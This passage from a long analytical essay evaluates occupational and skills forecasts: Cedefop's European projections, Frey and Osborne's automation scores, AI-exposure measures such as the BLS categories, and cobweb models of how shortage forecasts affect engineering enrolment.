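Cedefop also published an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario in 2008, which varied taxes, public spending, oil prices, trade barriers and world economic growth. The pessimistic scenario projected 8.1 million new jobs by 2015 and the optimistic one 18.0 million, compared with 13.3 million in the central forecast. All the scenarios used the same occupational shares within industries, so the range did not reflect uncertainty about how technology would change the mix of workers within an industry.

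The 27 occupations are also very broad. "Office clerks" alone covered 19.4 million people in 2010. The group includes typists, file clerks and data entry staff, and a forecast for it can be accurate even if one of those jobs is vanishing and another is growing fast. Cedefop's *Skills supply and demand in Europe* (2010) warns that its forecasts cannot guide decisions about very specific occupations, so they would be little help to a college deciding whether to close a secretarial course.

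### Replacement demand

Cedefop estimates job openings from workers leaving an occupation as well as from employment growth. No European survey followed enough workers over time, so Cedefop compares age groups across surveys. If there were 100,000 clerks aged 50 to 54 in one survey and 80,000 aged 55 to 59 in another five years later, about a fifth of the group has left. Cedefop applies such rates to the current workforce to estimate how many workers will need replacing.

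Cedefop expected far more openings from replacing people who left than from job growth. For 2010 to 2020, it forecast 73.1 million replacement openings and 7.2 million additional jobs. It expected the number of clerks to fall by 1.2 million, but still forecast 4.9 million openings for them because 6.1 million would need replacing. The next edition was similar, with 8 million new jobs and about 75 million replacements, according to a summary of Cedefop (2012).

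These openings are not comparable with the American ones. Cedefop's figure for clerks implies that about 2.5 percent of them leave each year, while the BLS figures imply that roughly 10 percent of bookkeeping clerks do. Much of the gap probably comes from definitions, because the BLS counts people who move from one occupation to another and Cedefop does not. The two methods could therefore give students very different numbers of openings for the same labour market.

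### Forecasting qualifications

The BLS lists the education that people typically need to enter each occupation, while Cedefop forecasts how many workers will hold low, medium and high qualifications, as well as the supply of people at each level. "Low" means lower secondary school at most, "medium" means upper secondary, including much vocational training, and "high" means a degree or similar.

Supply is easier to predict than demand. Most of the people who will be working in ten years have already left school, and older workers with few qualifications are retiring as better-educated young people replace them. Cedefop expected the number of people in the labour force with high qualifications to grow by 15.3 million between 2010 and 2020, and the number with low qualifications to fall by 15.0 million.

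Forecasting demand is much harder, since a survey shows which qualifications workers have and not which ones their jobs require. If a graduate takes a job in a shop, the share of shop workers with degrees rises. A trend fitted to that share will then show a growing "demand" for graduates in shops. Cedefop recognises the problem, and it also adjusts its demand figures to reconcile them with supply. The 2010 forecast for the EU, Norway and Switzerland shows the effect:

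| Qualification | In the labour force, 2020 | In employment, 2020 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 39.5 million | 34.1 million | 5.4 million |
| Medium | 123.9 million | 117.9 million | 6.0 million |
| High | 82.5 million | 82.5 million | 0.02 million |

The table's supply and demand figures for graduates in 2020 match almost perfectly, which shows that the demand figure contains little information independent of supply. The match should not be read as a forecast of almost no graduate unemployment anywhere in Europe, partly because the two columns count workers differently. Cedefop reported that demand for highly qualified people would rise by almost 16 million, and a minister could easily read this as a reason to expand universities. But if universities had been producing fewer graduates, the method would probably have found less demand for them.

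Cedefop qualified its headline numbers, advising readers not to interpret the results on imbalances "too literally". It expected some graduates to take jobs that had previously needed less education. In a 2012 briefing note, it warned that demand for skills would lag behind supply, which might leave people overqualified in the short term.

### The forecasts for 2015 and 2020

Cedefop's 2008 forecast, published just before the worst recession in decades, was that employment would grow from 210.7 million jobs in 2006 to 223.9 million in 2015. By December 2008 the European Commission thought the pessimistic scenario was more likely. In its 2010 forecast, Cedefop estimated that the crisis meant about 10 million fewer jobs than it would otherwise have expected.

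The first forecast left out Bulgaria and Romania, so subtracting those two countries from the second allows a rough check. The third column of the table assumes that the changes forecast for 2006 to 2015 would happen at a steady pace, and the last column gives the 2010 edition's estimates for the same countries. All figures are in millions.

| Occupational group | 2006 | Forecast for 2015 | Implied for 2010 | Later estimate for 2010 |
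|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managers | 18.4 | 21.1 | 19.6 | 18.6 |
| Professionals | 27.3 | 31.1 | 29.0 | 31.1 |
| Technicians | 34.0 | 38.7 | 36.1 | 37.1 |
| Clerks | 23.3 | 22.0 | 22.8 | 23.3 |
| Service and sales workers | 29.5 | 32.0 | 30.6 | 30.6 |
| Skilled farm and fishery workers | 7.8 | 6.1 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Craft workers | 28.8 | 27.4 | 28.2 | 27.0 |
| Machine operators and drivers | 17.3 | 17.9 | 17.6 | 17.2 |
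| Elementary occupations | 23.0 | 26.5 | 24.5 | 21.5 |
| All | 210.7 | 223.9 | 216.6 | 214.6 |

The forecast was almost exactly right for service workers and farm workers. It was about 2 million too low for professionals, who had already reached the number expected in 2015. It was 3 million too high for elementary occupations, such as cleaning and labouring, which need little training. Cedefop had expected employment in these occupations to grow strongly, but it shrank.

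Measured by the dissimilarity index, the share of jobs that a forecast puts in the wrong group, Cedefop's forecast misplaced about 2.2 percent of jobs by 2010. A naive benchmark that kept every group at its 2006 share would have misplaced 2.9 percent. Cedefop's trends therefore removed about a quarter of the benchmark's error, a larger proportion than the BLS has managed in its recent evaluations. However, extrapolation should do well over four years and nine broad groups. The 2010 figures are also Cedefop's own estimates from data available at the end of 2009, and some of the differences come from revisions to the surveys.

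The benchmark was closer for managers, clerks and elementary occupations. The result for clerks is the most relevant to technology. Clerical work had kept growing through decades of predictions that it would end, but Cedefop thought that computers had "at last begun to bite". It expected about half a million fewer clerks by 2010, but the later estimate shows almost no change. The 2010 edition forecast 22.0 million clerks in the same countries for 2020, the number that the first edition had forecast for 2015.

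The recession's effect on the forecast misses is hard to separate from technology's. The recession hit manufacturing and construction hardest, and these employ many craft workers and labourers, so some of the fall in their share of employment would have happened without any new machines. A recession can also speed up changes that technology would have caused later, and then the two effects cannot be separated even in principle.

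#### What happened by 2020

For 2020, Cedefop forecast 227.1 million jobs in the 27 countries that then belonged to the EU, and said that employment across the whole area it covered would not regain its 2008 peak. This was too pessimistic. According to Eurostat, about 240 million people were at work in the EU in 2019, before the pandemic. Even without Croatia, which joined in 2013 and has fewer than 2 million workers, the total was more than 10 million above the forecast. Revisions to the data can explain only a small part of the gap.

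Cedefop's *Future skill needs in Europe* (2016) made a similar error. It projected that European unemployment would return to its 2008 rate by 2030, but unemployment had fallen below that rate by 2019. The 2008 edition did not predict the crisis, and the later ones underestimated the recovery. These errors provide little evidence about technology, but they matter to anyone who used the totals to decide how many people to train.

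The qualification forecast seems to have been better:

| Share of employment | 2000 | 2010 | Forecast for 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low qualifications | 29.8% | 20.3% | 14.5% |
| Medium qualifications | 48.2% | 50.3% | 50.3% |
| High qualifications | 22.0% | 29.4% | 35.2% |

By 2020 graduates made up somewhat more than a third of European workers. The workforce forecast was therefore accurate, but this does not confirm that employers needed those graduates.

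Cedefop's 2010 occupational forecasts are harder to assess because the European survey adopted a new classification of jobs in 2011. The new classification defined managers more narrowly, for example, so comparing the forecast with later counts would suggest a sharp fall in the number of managers that did not happen.

The old categories were also inconsistent between countries. In the 2010 forecast, managers made up 15 percent of workers in the UK and 6 percent in Germany, a gap surely too wide to reflect firms' needs alone. The UK had 13 percent of all the jobs covered but 24 percent of the managers, and it supplied 30 percent of their projected growth. The forecast that Europe would need 1.4 million more managers therefore partly reflected British job titles, which made it less informative for students in other countries.

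Some detailed results changed direction between editions. Cedefop expected the number of teaching professionals to rise by 3 percent from 2006 to 2015. Two years later, it forecast a 7 percent fall from 2010 to 2020, although it expected employment in education to rise by 2 percent and the number of less qualified teaching staff to rise by 14 percent. The 2010 edition also forecast that health and social work would gain 1.4 million jobs while the occupational group that includes many nurses shrank slightly. These combinations are possible, but they seem to reflect trends in how countries classified their staff more than forecasts of how schools and hospitals would work.

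### Cedefop's own evaluation

Cedefop tested its first forecast in 2012, but only two years of outcomes were available:

| EU-25, average per year, 2006–08 | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in output | 2.7% | 1.9% |
| Growth in output per worker | about 2% | less than 0.5% |
| Growth in employment | 0.7% | about 1.5% |

Output grew more slowly than forecast, while employment grew about twice as fast as forecast. At the end of 2008 firms were already producing less but had not yet dismissed many workers, so output per worker looked unusually weak. Someone who looked only at employment might have concluded that the forecast had been too pessimistic, even though millions of people were about to lose their jobs.

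Besides checking the direction of change, the evaluation proposes comparing occupations' shares of employment after correcting for revisions to the starting year. Suppose a forecast has an occupation rising from 10 to 12 percent of jobs, and the actual share turns out to be 11 percent. The forecast missed the final share by one point, but if statisticians have since revised the starting share to 9 percent, it correctly predicted a gain of two points.

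Cedefop did not publish such scores for occupations. It compared charts of the 2008 forecast with charts of a 2011 update and found the broad patterns "surprisingly robust". Two forecasts by the same team using the same model tend to agree whether or not they are right. The lack of scores is a pity, because the team included two institutes with long experience of making national forecasts and checking their accuracy: ROA in the Netherlands, and the Warwick Institute for Employment Research, which produced the UK's *Working Futures* projections.

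On technology, the evaluation concluded that it was too early to assess the predicted trends. A test at the target dates of 2015 and 2020 would be far more informative than one after two years. It would show whether Cedefop's trends remain more accurate than the naive benchmark. Because Cedefop uses little judgement, the test could also settle whether the BLS gains anything from relying on it so heavily.

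#### Accuracy and usefulness

Cedefop and the European Commission both argue that forecasts should be judged by their usefulness rather than their accuracy. Cedefop gives the example of a forecaster who warns a blind person walking towards a cliff. The person turns back, so the forecast is completely wrong but very valuable. The Commission points out that governments all over the world pay for projections.

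The cliff example assumes that the warning was sound, but a forecaster who issues warnings at random will also be wrong most of the time. Only checking the facts can distinguish the two. If people changed course because of a skills forecast, there should be some evidence of it, such as a fall in enrolment on the courses it warned about. Nothing in the forecast for elementary occupations suggests that 3 million people avoided those jobs because Cedefop had said they would be plentiful. Governments' willingness to pay for forecasts is also weak evidence of their value, since governments paid for manpower planning too.

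A survey of users provides more direct evidence. ROA invited 255 people and 102 replied. Of these, 55 percent said that the forecast added much or very much value, and 13 percent said little or none. About half used it for policy recommendations, and about a third said that its results partly contradicted those of their own country. But the invitations went to country experts from Cedefop's workshops, participants in its conferences, and people who had asked for the detailed data, and some respondents had helped to make the forecast. That list would have included no students and few of the people who design courses.

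### The warning about ICT vacancies

The best-known European skills forecast of the period came from outside Cedefop. In March 2013 the Commission launched a "Grand Coalition for Digital Jobs" and warned, based on modelling by the consultancy empirica, that Europe could have up to 900,000 unfilled jobs in information and communication technology (ICT) by 2015. The Commission later moved the date to 2020 and lowered the figure to 756,000 and eventually to about 500,000.

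The figure was the difference between two forecasts, not a count of job advertisements. One forecast was how many ICT workers employers would hire if they could find them, and the other was how many would be available. A small error in either forecast therefore changes the gap a lot. Suppose the forecasts are 8.0 million and 7.1 million, a gap of 900,000. If the demand forecast is 5 percent too high, the true gap is only about 520,000. If it is 13 percent too high, there is no gap, and errors of that size are ordinary in occupational forecasting.

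Such a warning is also nearly impossible to check afterwards. Employment statistics count the people firms hired, not those they wanted to hire. When workers are scarce, some firms raise wages or train their own staff, and others buy the service from abroad or drop the project. The predicted vacancies then never appear, and it is unclear whether the forecast was wrong or the market adjusted. The Commission's repeated revisions are the best evidence available, and they suggest the original figure was too high or at least several years too early.

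### The 2023 forecast and AI

Cedefop's 2023 forecast runs to 2035. According to Cambridge Econometrics' project page, *CEDEFOP*, E3ME still produces the forecasts of industry employment and labour supply, and experts from each country still comment on the results. The forecasts put most new jobs in highly skilled occupations. Teachers are now among the occupations most in demand, though thirteen years earlier Cedefop expected their number to fall.

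The page lists the green transition, geopolitical tension, the aftermath of the pandemic and ageing as the challenges that the forecast helps users understand, but does not mention AI. The fastest-growing highly skilled groups in the forecast are legal, social and cultural occupations, ICT, and business and administration. These overlap heavily with the fields where the BLS has made most of its adjustments for AI and has since cut its projected growth for several occupations.

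Timing may partly explain the difference, since most of the data behind a 2023 forecast date from before ChatGPT. The methods would also produce such a difference if Cedefop still extends past shares, as it did in its first editions, without adjusting them by judgement as the BLS does. AI could then change the forecast only after its effects appeared in workforce surveys, unless a country's expert objected first.

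## Scores of how automatable or AI-exposed each job is

BLS and Cedefop both start from how an occupation has changed in the past. Other researchers instead list what people in each occupation do, judge how much of it a machine could do, and turn those judgements into a score. In principle, this lets them identify a vulnerable occupation before anyone in it has lost a job.

The best-known scores come from *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013), which estimated that 47 percent of American jobs were at risk of automation.

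### How Frey and Osborne scored 702 occupations

Frey and Osborne first held a workshop at Oxford, where a small group of economists and machine learning researchers labelled 70 occupations as either at risk or not at risk from automation in the next two decades. The group labelled only occupations it felt confident about, and judged 37 to be at risk and 33 not.

Frey and Osborne then used O*NET, a Department of Labor database that rates how much each occupation requires abilities such as originality, persuasion and finger dexterity. They trained a program called a classifier to find which traits distinguish the two sets of labelled jobs, and used it to calculate a probability of automation for 702 occupations. About 47 percent of American jobs were in occupations with a probability above 70 percent, which they counted as high risk.

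Jobs in factories, offices and transport mostly scored high, while jobs in education and health care scored low. Atalay (2020), in *How Accurate Are Long-Run Employment Projections?*, points out that occupations needing a lot of dexterity tended to get higher scores, even though Frey and Osborne had listed dexterity among the abilities that machines lack. This is probably because factory jobs need dexterity and workshop participants thought many factory jobs were easy to automate. The classifier picks up whatever separates the two lists of jobs, which may not be what makes a job hard for a machine.

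The classifier reproduced the workshop's labels well. The accuracy rates in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (Walsh, 2017) imply that it identified 30 of the 37 occupations labelled at risk and wrongly flagged two of the other 33. But these rates only measure agreement with the workshop participants, and in 2013 nobody could check their labels against what computers would later do.

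Walsh therefore gave the same 70 occupations to much larger groups. On average, 200 AI researchers labelled 31.1 of them as at risk and 101 robotics experts labelled 29.0, 16 to 22 percent fewer than the workshop had. Readers of a news website averaged 36.5, almost the same as the workshop. Individual answers varied much more than these averages, with a standard deviation of over 10 occupations in every group.

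The specialists were more cautious partly because they expected slow progress. The AI researchers' median estimate was that computers would have an even chance of doing most human jobs as well as a typical person by 2061. AI has advanced much faster than that date suggests, so their lower count is not necessarily more accurate.

### Why a later estimate was only 9 percent

In 2016 the economists Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn objected that people with the same job title do different work. One bookkeeper may enter invoices all day while another mostly advises clients, but Frey and Osborne gave every bookkeeper the same probability of automation. Arntz and colleagues used an OECD survey that asks workers how often they do particular tasks to calculate a probability for each worker. Only 9 percent of American workers had a probability above 70 percent.

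Stephany and Lorenz (2021) found in *The Future of Employment Revisited* that most of the gap comes from a technical choice. Frey and Osborne's model started from yes-or-no labels, which tends to produce probabilities near 0 or 100 percent. Arntz and colleagues used a "fractional" model, which starts from probabilities and tends to produce results nearer the middle. The gap is therefore a weaker argument than it seems for studying tasks rather than occupations.

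Suppose ten occupations of equal size have an average probability of automation of 50 percent. A yes-or-no model might give five of them 90 percent and the other five 10 percent, which would put half of all jobs at high risk. A fractional model might spread the ten between 32 and 68 percent, which would put no jobs at high risk. The average and the order of the occupations are the same in both cases.

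Stephany and Lorenz tested this in Austria, where published estimates of the share of workers at high risk ranged from 9 to 54 percent. They asked 35 experts from industry and AI research whether algorithms or mobile robots would, within ten years, take over the characteristic tasks of each of the country's 100 most common occupations "to a significant degree". At least three-quarters of the experts agreed on 45 occupations. Stephany and Lorenz used these agreed labels in a yes-or-no model and the experts' average opinions in a fractional one. The fractional model put far fewer workers at high risk, but the ranking of broad occupational groups hardly changed.

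The study is small and did not recalculate the American figures, but it gives good reason to distrust any headline number that depends on a cut-off such as 70 percent. Frey and Osborne wrote that 47 percent of employment was "at risk", but people tend to read more into the number than that. Even Stephany and Lorenz describe it as an estimate that half of employment "will be automated".

### Atalay's test against actual job growth

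The ranking is easier to test than the headline figure. Atalay, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, sorted American jobs into about 100 groups and calculated how much each group's share of employment changed between 2010 and 2019. He then checked how well the BLS projections and Frey and Osborne's scores accounted for the differences. He also tested an index of how easily work could move abroad, which is low for jobs that require face-to-face contact or presence on site.

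| Predictor | Period | Variation explained | Reduction in typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLS projection | 2000–10 | 16.3% | 9% |
| BLS projection | 2010–19 | 25.6% | 14% |
| Automation score | 2010–19 | 18.5% | 10% |
| Offshorability index | 2010–19 | 6.5% | 3% |
| BLS projection and automation score together | 2010–19 | 33.9% | 19% |

The "variation explained" (R²) is zero for a predictor no better than guessing that every group would grow at the average rate, and 100 percent for one that accounts for every difference in growth. A result of 25.6 percent means that the squared errors were 25.6 percent smaller than with that simple guess, not that BLS was right about a quarter of the occupations. Squaring makes the improvement look larger, so the last column gives the reduction in the typical error, 1 − √(1 − R²).

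Adding the automation score to the BLS projection explained a further 8.3 percent of the variation. This is less than the 18.5 percent that the score explained by itself, because BLS already expected many of the jobs with high scores to decline. To isolate what the score added, Atalay compared the part of the score that the BLS projections did not account for with the part of actual growth that BLS had not predicted.

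In its 2010 projections, BLS expected the number of telemarketers to grow by 7 percent over the decade, but it fell by almost half. Frey and Osborne had given the occupation a 99 percent probability of automation. Their score correctly pointed to a decline, although automation was not the main cause.

The score may also be less forward-looking than it seems. It has a correlation of 0.79 with an older index of how routine each job is. Routine work had been declining for decades, so a score that mostly identifies routine jobs would have predicted growth in the 2010s fairly well just by extending that trend, even if it contained no information about new technology.

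BLS's result is more impressive than the comparison of 25.6 and 18.5 percent suggests. Both figures come from fitting a straight line to the outcomes, and for BLS that line was almost the same as the projections. When BLS projected that one group's share would grow 10 percentage points faster than another's, it grew 10.8 points faster on average. Frey and Osborne did not give growth rates, so a forecaster in 2013 could not tell how much decline to expect from a score of 90 percent. They also published in September 2013, when about a third of the test period was over.

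Heppner criticizes BLS for projecting too little change in the mix of jobs. Atalay's results imply that actual changes were indeed about twice as spread out as BLS projected. But the fitted line for BLS shows that doubling every projected change would have made the projections worse, because BLS did not know which occupations would change more. Since BLS could explain only a quarter of the variation, it was right to make cautious projections.

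#### A good ranking with a bad headline

Atalay's regression for the automation score was:

growth in share of employment, 2010–19 = 10.5% − 22.7% × probability of automation

The share of employment would have grown by 10.5 percent for an occupation with a probability of zero and fallen by 12.2 percent for one that was certain to be automated. Because total employment was growing, the number of jobs in the latter would have fallen by less. The score did distinguish growing occupations from shrinking ones, but those with a probability near 100 percent tended to decline only moderately over nine years.

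R² cannot reveal this problem. If Frey and Osborne had divided every probability by five, the score would have explained the same 18.5 percent of the variation, but no occupation would have passed the 70 percent cut-off, and the headline figure would have been zero instead of 47 percent. Handel's employment data provide a rough check on that figure: occupations that shrank by a quarter or more per decade from 1999 to 2018 had held only 9 percent of jobs.

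Atalay suggests BLS could improve its projections by adding such scores. For 2019 to 2029, BLS expected financial clerks and supervisors of sales workers to lose share at a similar rate. With the automation score added, the clerks would lose share about 12 percentage points faster. This assumes the score would predict as well in the 2020s as it did in the 2010s. Atalay also found that all the predictors performed worse for detailed occupations than for 100 broader groups, and students usually train for a detailed occupation.

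### Old scores and new AI

In 2026 the Chicago Fed compared Frey and Osborne's risk classes with what happened to employment between 2019 and 2024. It could match 73 occupations:

| Frey and Osborne's risk class | Occupations | Average change in employment | Average change in wages | Average AI applicability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 36 | −2.6% | +25.9% | 17.1% |
| Moderate | 18 | −6.3% | +21.4% | 20.7% |
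| Low | 19 | +1.9% | +23.5% | 28.1% |

On average, low-risk occupations did best, but those at moderate risk did worse than those at high risk. Each class has so few occupations that a single one can change the result. In the high-risk class, employment of models, who show clothes and other products, rose by 130.6 percent. Without them, the average would be about −6.4 percent. In the low-risk class, employment of surgical and physician assistants appears to have fallen by 78.7 percent, probably because of a mismatch between job categories. Without them, the average would be about +6.4 percent. The old ranking was therefore probably more accurate than the averages indicate.

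Employment changes still varied widely within each risk class. Among high-risk occupations, the number of switchboard operators fell by 47.5 percent, while the number of forklift and other industrial truck drivers rose by 28.0 percent. Frey and Osborne had given both occupations a probability of automation above 90 percent.

The last column of the table, which matters most for AI, uses a 2025 measure of how applicable AI is to each occupation's work. Tomlinson and colleagues at Microsoft based it on what people do with the company's AI assistant, Copilot. In this sample, AI tended to be more applicable to the occupations Frey and Osborne had considered safer from automation. For example, they gave web developers a 4.2 percent chance of automation, but current AI can do much of what web developers do. The experts Stephany and Lorenz consulted in the winter of 2017–18 made a similar mistake.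 Of those who answered, 79 percent expected machines to take over much of the work of heavy truck drivers within ten years, and only 36 percent expected this for software developers.

Atalay's test is therefore weak evidence for today's exposure scores. It shows that a score based mainly on routine work predicted job growth in a decade when routine work was declining. The new scores rank jobs very differently, so researchers need to test them separately.

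The results so far are mixed. The Chicago Fed found that the occupations where AI was most applicable gained jobs overall between 2019 and 2024. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a study from the investment firm Apollo, covered 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. It measured exposure by how people use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and compared how highly exposed occupations and others changed after 2023. It found no detectable effect on employment, but real wage growth was 6.7 percent lower in the exposed occupations. The difference was 24.3 percent for service workers, and there was no significant effect for top earners.

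Edlich and Slok think employers are keeping the gains from AI by holding down pay instead of cutting staff. That is possible, but their comparison is valid only if wages in the two sets of occupations would have moved in parallel without AI. Low-paid workers' wages had risen unusually fast during the labour shortages after the pandemic, and a return to normal wage growth could look much like an effect of AI.

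AI may affect job openings before it affects employment. Goldman Sachs economists reported in 2026 that openings had fallen below their pre-pandemic level in occupations where AI could substitute for workers, according to the Daily Herald. Openings had fallen more gradually where AI mainly assisted workers or where exposure was low. This suggests that exposure scores should distinguish substitution from assistance, which many do not.

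### The BLS exposure categories

In August 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics published a classification of AI exposure that combines five existing measures. Three estimate theoretical exposure, or what AI could do. Felten, Raj and Seamans asked survey respondents whether ten applications of AI were related to the abilities that jobs require. Eloundou and colleagues had experts and the language model GPT-4 judge whether such a model could at least halve the time a task takes. Eisfeldt and colleagues applied almost the same test using an older model, GPT-3.5.

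The other two measures are based on observed use. Anthropic's measure matches work-related use of Claude to the tasks of each occupation, and gives more weight to tasks that people hand over to the AI than to those where it assists them. Microsoft's measure does something similar with Copilot and also accounts for how often the AI succeeds. Neither measure records who was using the AI. If a shop owner asks Claude to check a lease, that can add to the measured exposure of lawyers even if no lawyer used it.

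BLS ranked occupations on each measure, from 0 for the least exposed to nearly 1 for the most. It then took the median of the three ranks for theoretical exposure and the median of the two for observed use. An occupation with theoretical ranks of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 and observed ranks of 0.7 and 0.5 would score 0.8 and 0.6. BLS then used a clustering program to group the 831 occupations by similar scores into low, moderate, high and very high exposure. Some measures did not cover every occupation, so BLS estimated 211 of the 4,155 ranks.

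According to TechInformed, 206 occupations, about a quarter of the total, are in the "very high" category. The categories only compare occupations with one another, so this figure doesn't measure how much work AI can do. If AI became twice as capable at every job, the ranks and categories would stay the same.

BLS says that its categories are not forecasts of employment, wages or productivity, or estimates of how likely employers are to adopt AI or replace workers with it. The categories do not distinguish between AI that does a task and AI that helps a worker do it, and a low category does not mean that an occupation is safe.

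The categories are also out of date, because the theoretical measures assume AI no more capable than that of mid-2023 and most of the five sources leave out image and video generation, which matters for occupations such as graphic design. All five treat an occupation as a collection of separate tasks. If AI can do nine of an engineer's ten tasks but the law requires an engineer to do the tenth, the occupation will look almost fully exposed even though every project still needs an engineer.

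Measures of AI exposure are often related, so agreement between them can be weaker evidence than it looks. *AI and Jobs* (2025), by the Economic Innovation Group (EIG), a think tank, gave its labour market findings extra weight because they were consistent across five measures of exposure. But all five of BLS's sources, for example, rely on O*NET's descriptions of jobs. Eisfeldt and colleagues borrowed their test from Eloundou and colleagues, and Anthropic counts only tasks that Eloundou's ratings identify as ones AI could speed up. An error in Eloundou's ratings would therefore affect two of BLS's five sources, and a flaw in the test would affect three.

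### Exposed occupations and their official projections

Customer service representatives and web developers are both in the "very high" exposure category, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) projects that from 2025 to 2035 employment will fall by about 5 percent for customer service representatives and grow by almost 4 percent for web developers. Exposure scores describe the work that AI could do, but employment also depends on how much of that work customers want. For instance, in its 2024–34 projections, BLS expected information security analysts to gain share because cyberattacks were increasing, which an exposure score would not include. BLS expected AI tools to offset only a little of the extra demand.

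The pattern is similar for broad groups. The economists Michael Horrigan and Erik Vasilauskas scored 2,087 work activities for exposure to AI and other digital automation. Nearly all jobs in law and in business and finance were in the most exposed quarter, as were about three-quarters of computing jobs, according to the Upjohn Institute's *Horrigan returns to BLS to present AI and future of work research* (2026). The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that by 2035 employment will grow 2.9 percent in legal occupations, 5.5 percent in business and finance, and 7.3 percent in computing, compared with 3.5 percent across all occupations.

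Within the most exposed quarter, the projections differ sharply by the education that people typically need to enter the occupation:

| Typical entry requirement | Projected change in employment, 2024–34 |
|---|---|
| Bachelor's degree or higher | +7.2% |
| Some college or an associate's degree | −4.2% |
| High school diploma or less | −3.6% |

The Upjohn Institute suggests that AI may complement professionals while taking over routine clerical work. The table contains only projections, so it can't show that a degree protects against AI, though a student could easily read it that way. BLS adjusts for AI cautiously and otherwise relies mostly on past trends, in which many graduate occupations were growing and clerical ones were shrinking. The same split would appear in the projections if AI had no effect, or if its effect on graduates had not yet appeared in the data.

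Low exposure does not reliably predict growth either. Physical work generally ranked low in Horrigan and Vasilauskas's scores, but of the 30 occupations that the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects to shrink fastest by 2035, 13 are in production and six are in mining, construction or repair, while only nine are office jobs. It projects declines of 18.9 percent for roof bolters in mines, 16.4 percent for carpet installers and 15.1 percent for sewing machine operators. A student who used such a ranking to avoid AI could therefore end up in an occupation that is shrinking for other reasons.

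Exposure scores and projections are also no longer independent, because BLS has used the scores of Felten and Eloundou to choose occupations for research. If projections for exposed occupations become more pessimistic, some of the change may come from the scores, so agreement between the two would not confirm either.

Using scores to decide which occupations to monitor is more defensible than using them as forecasts. California's employment agency plans to combine its own employment data with exposure measures to monitor changes in the labour market, according to its *EDD Issues Statement on New U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistic AI-Exposure Categories*. If employment in a highly exposed occupation starts to fall much faster than BLS projected, the agency could notice within a year or two, long before BLS evaluates the projection.

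## How shortage forecasts move students, and why supply overshoots

Students who choose engineering because engineers are scarce start work together about four years later, which can turn the shortage into a surplus. BLS projections don't show such surpluses because the BLS assumes that supply will match demand.

### The cobweb model

Economists call the resulting cycle a cobweb, after the pattern it makes on a graph of supply and demand. Richard Freeman applied the idea to engineering in *A Cobweb Model of the Supply and Starting Salary of New Engineers* (1976).

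The National Academy of Engineering's *Understanding the Educational and Career Pathways of Engineers* (2018) explains how a shortage of engineers turns into a glut and back again. An event such as the founding of NASA in 1958 suddenly raises demand for engineers. Universities cannot train more right away, so salaries jump and employers complain of a shortage. The high salaries attract more students. When they graduate, salaries drop, people start to talk of a glut, and fewer students enrol, which leads to the next shortage.

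Two equations are enough to show the cycle. Salaries are in thousands of dollars and graduates in thousands:

salary = 200 − graduates

graduates four years later = 20 + 0.8 × salary

With 100 graduates the salary is 100, which attracts another cohort of 100, so nothing changes. Now suppose employers want 20 more graduates at every salary, and the first equation becomes salary = 220 − graduates. There are still only 100 graduates, so the salary jumps to 120 and attracts a cohort of 116. Their arrival cuts the salary to 104, which attracts only 103. The salary then recovers to 117, and the next cohort is 113. The numbers eventually settle near 109 graduates and a salary of 111. The first cohort to respond therefore had 16 extra graduates, 7 more than the lasting increase of 9.

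Each cohort misses the resting point by 0.8 times as much as the one before, so the swings die out. If students responded more strongly to salaries, with a factor above 1, the swings would grow. The example exaggerates the swings because it treats each cohort as the whole supply, while real graduates join a much larger number of working engineers.

Freeman's model has held up fairly well. A Virginia Tech thesis, *Engineering undergraduate enrollment and the engineering labor market* (1988), extended it to 1986 and found that research spending and engineers' relative starting salaries were important influences on how many freshmen chose engineering. But students may not be as short-sighted as the simple version assumes. Ryoo and Rosen (2004), in *The Engineering Labor Market*, found that enrolment was "remarkably sensitive" to career prospects, and that a model in which students partly look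 ahead fitted the data reasonably well. In their model, high existing enrolment in engineering courses deters new students, so supply swings less than in a simple cobweb model. Immigration also reduces the swings, since employers can recruit engineers from abroad within about a year.

Looking ahead helps only with changes people can foresee. Borghans et al. (1996), in *Labor-Market Information and the Choice of Vocational Specialization*, studied pupils at Dutch technical schools and found large mismatches caused by changes the pupils had not anticipated. A new technology is likely to cause this kind of change.

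### How a forecast can damp or enlarge the swings

A good forecast could remove the cycle. If officials announced that the salary would settle at 111 and every student acted on that, 109 would graduate four years later and the forecast would come true. Even if only half the students believed it and the rest looked at current salaries, the swings would be much smaller.

Many shortage forecasts work differently. Like the European warning about ICT vacancies, they subtract a forecast of supply from a forecast of demand. The National Research Council's *Forecasting Demand and Supply of Doctoral Scientists and Engineers* (2000) calls these "gap" models and points out that they neglect adjustments in salaries. In the example, employers would hire 120 graduates at the old salary of 100 and there are only 100, so a gap model reports a shortage of 20. Suppose colleges and students respond to salaries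 as before but also add half of any reported shortage to the next cohort, and subtract half of any reported surplus:

| Years after demand rises | Students look only at current salaries | Half believe an accurate forecast | Students and colleges also act on a reported gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 116 | 112 | 126 |
| 8 | 103 | 107 | 92 |
| 12 | 113 | 109 | 136 |
| 16 | 105 | 109 | 79 |

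In the last column, the first cohort to respond earns 94, less than engineers earned before demand rose. The swings then grow, as they would whenever people acted on more than a fifth of the reported gap. The forecaster correctly measured the shortage on the day of the calculation, but students had already learned of it from high salaries, so the forecast made them respond to the same shortage twice.

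To damp the cycle, a forecaster must know something that salaries do not yet reflect, especially when demand will turn. According to the National Academies' *Neglected Margins of Adjustment*, participants in the National Research Council's workshop doubted that anyone could predict this, because turning points appear in the data only years after they happen. Ryoo and Rosen similarly concluded that governments should not subsidise technical training ahead of demand unless they know more about the future than the people in the market.

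### The shortfall of 675,000 scientists and engineers

The best-known American shortage forecast came from the National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal agency that funds basic research. In April 1987 its policy analysts published a study called *The Science and Engineering Pipeline*. It projected a cumulative shortfall of 692,000 bachelor's degrees in natural science and engineering between 1985 and 2010, according to testimony Wells gave Congress on behalf of its auditors (*NSF Review*, 1992). Later drafts put the shortfall at 675,000 by 2006, the figure that became famous.

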